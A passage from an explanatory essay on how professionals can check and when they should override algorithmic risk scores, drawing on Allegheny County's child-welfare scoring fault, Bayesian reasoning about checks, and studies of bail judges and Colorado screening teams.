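An analyst could have found the error quickly. In the reanalysis, 78% of the scores shown differed from the corrected ones. An analyst who picked three referrals at random and recalculated their scores from the records would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A few mismatches might have had innocent causes, such as a change in the alleged perpetrator, but investigating the mismatches would soon have led to the false zeros. Comparing how often each input was zero in live use and in the historical data would also have revealed the error.

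Just before the launch, researchers checked that the county's data system was running the model properly by calculating scores for the same people in that system and in their own research system. But they used historical records, so the test could miss faults in how the system queried live records, which is where the false zeros came from. Managers also reviewed monthly quality reports from the launch onward, but the fault lasted more than two years.

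The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that by April 2019 staff could also use the tool itself to report a score that seemed wrong or surprising. These reports could connect the two kinds of work, since the screener knows which score looks odd and an analyst can recalculate it. For that to work, someone has to investigate the reports and tell staff what they found. Otherwise, a screener who has corrected the case in front of them has little reason to spend time on a second report. The studies of the fault don't mention any reports from staff, so it isn't clear whether these helped uncover it.

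An undiscovered fault can also lead people to draw the wrong conclusions about staff. While the fault lasted, Allegheny's screeners investigated reports about black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same shown score. The shown scores of white children were more likely to be too high, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that the gap shrank to 0.2 points after adjusting for whether each score was too high, too low or correct. Without that adjustment, the gap looks like racial bias in the screeners' decisions.

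## When does a check give real grounds to trust or reject a score?

A check gives grounds to trust a risk model only if an unreliable model would probably have failed it. Many informal checks don't meet this standard. Caseworkers in Douglas County expected a family with 29 earlier contacts to score high, and it did. They learned little about the model from this, because almost any model that counts past contacts would give that family a high score, including one that gets most other families wrong.

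### How much should a passed check count?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the answer as a formula:

odds that the system is reliable after a pass = odds before × (share of reliable systems that pass / share of unreliable systems that pass)

Suppose a user gives a system a 50% chance of being reliable, or odds of 1. If 95% of reliable systems and 80% of unreliable ones pass a check, a pass raises the odds to 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and the user's confidence to only 54%. If 10% of unreliable systems pass instead, the odds rise to 9.5 and the confidence to 90%.

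| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reliable systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unreliable systems that pass | 80% | 10% |
| Confidence after a pass | 54% | 90% |
| Confidence after a failure | 20% | 5% |

Even when passing a check is a poor reason to trust a system, failing it can be a fairly good reason to doubt the system. Unreliable systems, for example, fail the weak check four times as often as reliable ones.

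The user's confidence before the check also matters. A user who starts out only 10% confident in a score, perhaps because the vendor's last two products failed, should be about 51% confident after the score passes the strong check.

Repeating a weak check helps if the results are independent. Ten passes multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times, which brings the confidence to 85%. But repeated checks often miss the same faults. Suppose 75% of unreliable systems have a fault the check can never reveal, and the other 25% have a fault it misses one time in five. A single check then passes 80% of unreliable systems, as before. Ten checks still pass the 75% with the hidden fault and almost none of the others. If every reliable system that passes once also passes every repeat, ten passes bring the confidence to 56%, barely higher than after one pass. For example, if a model puts too much weight on history,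 a screener could correctly predict high scores for ten families with long histories without detecting the fault.

The strength of a check also depends on the kind of fault. Recalculating three scores from the original records would almost certainly have exposed Allegheny's false zeros, but it would never reveal that a model's weights were badly chosen.

Users rarely know the percentages the formula requires, but experiments with planted flaws can supply them. When Liu and Yang tested a language model as an auditor, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of deliberately flawed models, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models. A user who started at even odds and heard only that the audit had "found problems" should therefore be only 52% or 53% confident that the audited model had a planted flaw.

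### What makes trust warranted?

People often trust a system for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They consider a system trustworthy if it can meet a stated "contract", for example that its probabilities match actual rates. A well-funded developer may produce both a good model and a polished screen. If a loan officer trusts the model because of the screen, that trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, because the officer would still trust the model if it got worse.

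Researchers can test this with an experiment in which they measure how much people trust a system, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. Allegheny nearly ran this experiment when it repaired the false zeros, but the closer match between scores and decisions afterward had other possible explanations.

The definition is hard for a caseworker to apply, because they can't make the model worse to see what happens and may not know why they trust it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that asking people whether they trust a system can't separate warranted from unwarranted trust. But a caseworker can ask what they would have seen by now if the system were unreliable. If they would have seen nothing different, their trust comes from something other than the system's reliability. Jacovi and colleagues apply the same idea to formal tests, which they think only a system that can keep the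 contract should be able to pass. Few real tests are that strict, and Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a weaker test gives.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that the goal is to avoid both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. By that standard, a study that finds only that an explanation increased trust hasn't shown an improvement.

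Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's result without any insight into how the model produced it, if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence they cite for that reliability includes tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. They note that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

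The best objection is that a good record can go out of date. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that correctly diagnoses severe cancer more readily in patients from one zip code because a toxic factory there raises their risk. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep diagnosing severe cancer too often there, and surgeons may remove tumors that would never have caused harm. This overtreatment is hard to notice, and Véliz and colleagues think only a randomized trial would reveal it.

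In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to critics that their list of evidence can be extended. They add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. That would help in the factory example, since a doctor who knew that the model used zip codes might think of the closure. But this requirement is also a concession, because a doctor who has to know the inputs needs some insight into the model.

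Others hold that users need to understand the reasons for a result. This view is most convincing when the result contains a value judgment. Véliz and colleagues point out that if a model recommends a course of chemotherapy, the doctor and patient may be unable to tell what assumptions about pain tolerance or the value of a longer life went into the recommendation. They couldn't learn this from a record of accurate predictions.

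Durán and Jongsma object that an explanation usually comes from a second program, which the user can't inspect either. The user then needs a reason to trust the explanation, and so on. A system can also be unreliable even when its explanation is clear. *Beyond transparency* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that identifies criminal suspects. Seeing how it works would seem to justify believing its results, even though outside evidence shows that it is unreliable.

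The objection about second programs doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read, because users can see from its weights how it computes the score. A pretrial risk tool that just adds up points, described below, predicted misconduct about as well as a much more complex model, so insisting on readable models doesn't always defeat the purpose of using AI, though Durán and Jongsma suspect it would. But as Jacovi and colleagues point out, even a readable model helps only users who know what good reasons look like, and in the apartment-price experiments, seeing the weights didn't make people better at catching large mistakes.

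For a professional, these positions conflict less than they seem to. A system's track record shows how often it is right, and the reasons behind a score can sometimes show that a particular case is an exception.

In a model proposed by Schlicker and colleagues, nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so users infer it from cues, such as a visible mistake, a colleague's opinion or a published accuracy figure. The inference succeeds only if the cue is relevant and available, and the user notices it and interprets it correctly. In Allegheny, a zero in place of four referrals was a highly relevant cue, but the screen didn't show it. In the Colorado agency that Grimon and Mills studied, the screen showed the predicted percentages, but teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

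### The broken leg

Even a very reliable system can be wrong about a particular case. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes how reliability gives users "defeasible reasons" to use a result, meaning reasons that further facts can overturn.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that justifies rejecting a score. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but any sensible person would ignore it after hearing from the professor's doctor that he has just broken his leg.

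The broken leg is a good reason to reject the score because it is certain, it practically settles the question, and the formula leaves it out. Formulas leave out such rare facts because the data contain too few examples to give them a weight. Most facts that professionals cite against a score are weaker reasons. A father with a criminal record who moved out last month, for example, may move back, and nobody knows how much his absence lowers the risk.

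Meehl thought that people find "broken legs", special facts that justify overriding a prediction, far too often. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. A professional notices some special fact in 60 of the 100 cases the model gets wrong, but also in 90 of the 900 it gets right. Reversing the prediction whenever the fact appears would correct 60 mistakes and create 90 new ones. This is an easy error to make because the fact is six times as common among the model's mistakes as among its correct predictions, so it looks like an excellent warning sign.

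A fact does more good than harm here only if it is more than nine times as common among the wrong predictions as among the right ones. A true broken leg easily meets this standard, but it might turn up in only five of the 1,000 cases.

The calculation treats investigating a safe family and missing a child in danger as equally bad mistakes. If hotline staff think missing the child is much worse, they can reasonably override low scores on weaker evidence.

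### Do overrides improve results?

Some of the best evidence comes from American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A tool added up points for facts such as earlier arrests and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

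It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, however skilled both are, and nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. The researchers dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge's results with those the tool would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

For the second, they relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could see how such defendants behaved when free. They then extrapolated from these defendants to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. Without this extrapolation, the data were compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

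At the same release rates, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The more and less skilled judges went against the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seemed to differ in how they used facts that the tool didn't have. For example, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. In a survey, the less skilled judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled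 judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

The two groups had similar years of experience, so seniority is a poor guide to whose overrides to trust. A court couldn't easily pick out the best judges from their results either, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise.

The findings depend on the extrapolation, although other ways of doing it gave similar results. The judges also had little information that the tool lacked. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. Professionals who know more about their cases might do better.

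Following a tool's recommendations more often isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

Child-welfare teams may be better at choosing when to depart from a score. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, hospital admissions for injuries fell although teams with the score didn't investigate more high-scoring children. Two other results suggest that these teams got better at deciding whom to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Among children who weren't investigated, those whose team had the score later made somewhat fewer hospital visits of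 the kinds associated with maltreatment, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. This evidence is weaker because they had to simulate the results of the tool deciding alone. Legal and practical obstacles prevented them from testing this on a group of families.

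Unlike the bail judges, the Colorado teams had important information that their model lacked, the caller's account of what was happening now. They also discussed each case in groups of about five. Either difference could explain why their judgment added something, but no study has separated their effects.

### The racial gap in Allegheny

Overrides can also affect how an agency treats different groups. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared what Allegheny's staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They then repeated the analysis with better data from the county and reported the corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

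| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool alone, all scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory screen-ins only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The researchers' main comparison is between a gap of 18 points for the tool alone and 7 points for staff. The tool's figure assumes that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated, which was never the county's rule. The researchers chose this cutoff partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as staff actually made. But in the corrected data, about 59% of these children would have been investigated using the tool alone, compared with about 47% investigated by staff, so part of the difference between the gaps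 may come from the cutoff. The tool's gap is also wider than the staff's if only the mandatory screen-ins are counted, so the direction of the finding seems reliable.

It is less clear that staff were correcting the tool. The gap in their decisions was nearly as small before they had it, so they may have kept deciding as they had before. The analysis also used repaired scores, but staff had seen different scores for many families because of the false zeros.

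In interviews, staff said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, which is more common among Black families. Some consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One caseworker described a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and hadn't seen a dentist for five years. The caseworker thought the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Others, including a supervisor, described the smaller gap as an unintended effect of looking at each case as a whole.

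A smaller racial gap in screening rates doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate. A county that chose families by lottery would have no racial gap, but its decisions would be useless. Screening rates alone can't distinguish between two possible explanations for a gap. If people report Black families more readily for the same behavior, the tool's inputs exaggerate those families' risk, and narrowing the gap makes decisions more accurate. If a larger share of the Black children in the caseload are really in danger, narrowing the gap could leave some of them without help.

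Stapleton and colleagues tried to measure accuracy directly, but whether the tool or staff came out ahead depended on the data. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate was correct if neither happened. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. They no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

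Better data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an investigation makes a removal more likely, and without one a second report is more likely.

### When the score and the override are both right

Staff were also assessing something different from what the tool predicted. The tool predicted risk over the next two years, while the staff whom Cheng and colleagues observed asked whether there was food in the fridge or whether a child was alone with someone dangerous. Because of this target mismatch, an override can be right even when the score is right.

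One caseworker had a report about a child already in custody. A judge had ordered the agency to look into the family after a juvenile probation hearing. The family had many earlier referrals, and the tool gave the highest score, 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would achieve nothing while the child was locked up. This could be sensible even if the family's long-term risk was as high as the tool estimated.

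The law can have the same effect. In the Colorado county, teams had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a low score. They were not supposed to investigate a new allegation that didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child had a very high score.

Mismatches also arise because the families at greatest risk aren't always the ones an agency can help most. Suppose one family has a 40% risk of serious harm to a child, but caseworkers visited last month and another visit would lower the risk only to 38%. A second family has a 15% risk, which a visit would lower to 5%. If both scores are correct and the agency has time for one visit, it should visit the second family, even though that family's score is lower.

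Grimon and Mills think the Colorado teams may have reasoned that another investigation might add little for some of the children with the highest score, since about 30% of them had already been investigated in the previous year. This explanation fits the trial's results, but the trial didn't measure what each family stood to gain.

Sometimes the disagreement is about values. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the same estimate, so a more accurate model wouldn't settle the disagreement.

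An agency that wants to learn from its overrides therefore has to know what staff disagreed with. If a caseworker thinks the risk is lower than the score suggests, the agency can eventually check such cases against their outcomes. If the caseworker accepts the risk but sees no use in a visit, a later removal doesn't show that either the caseworker or the model was wrong. The bail judges could seldom defend an override this way, because the law required them to consider only the kind of risk their tool predicted.
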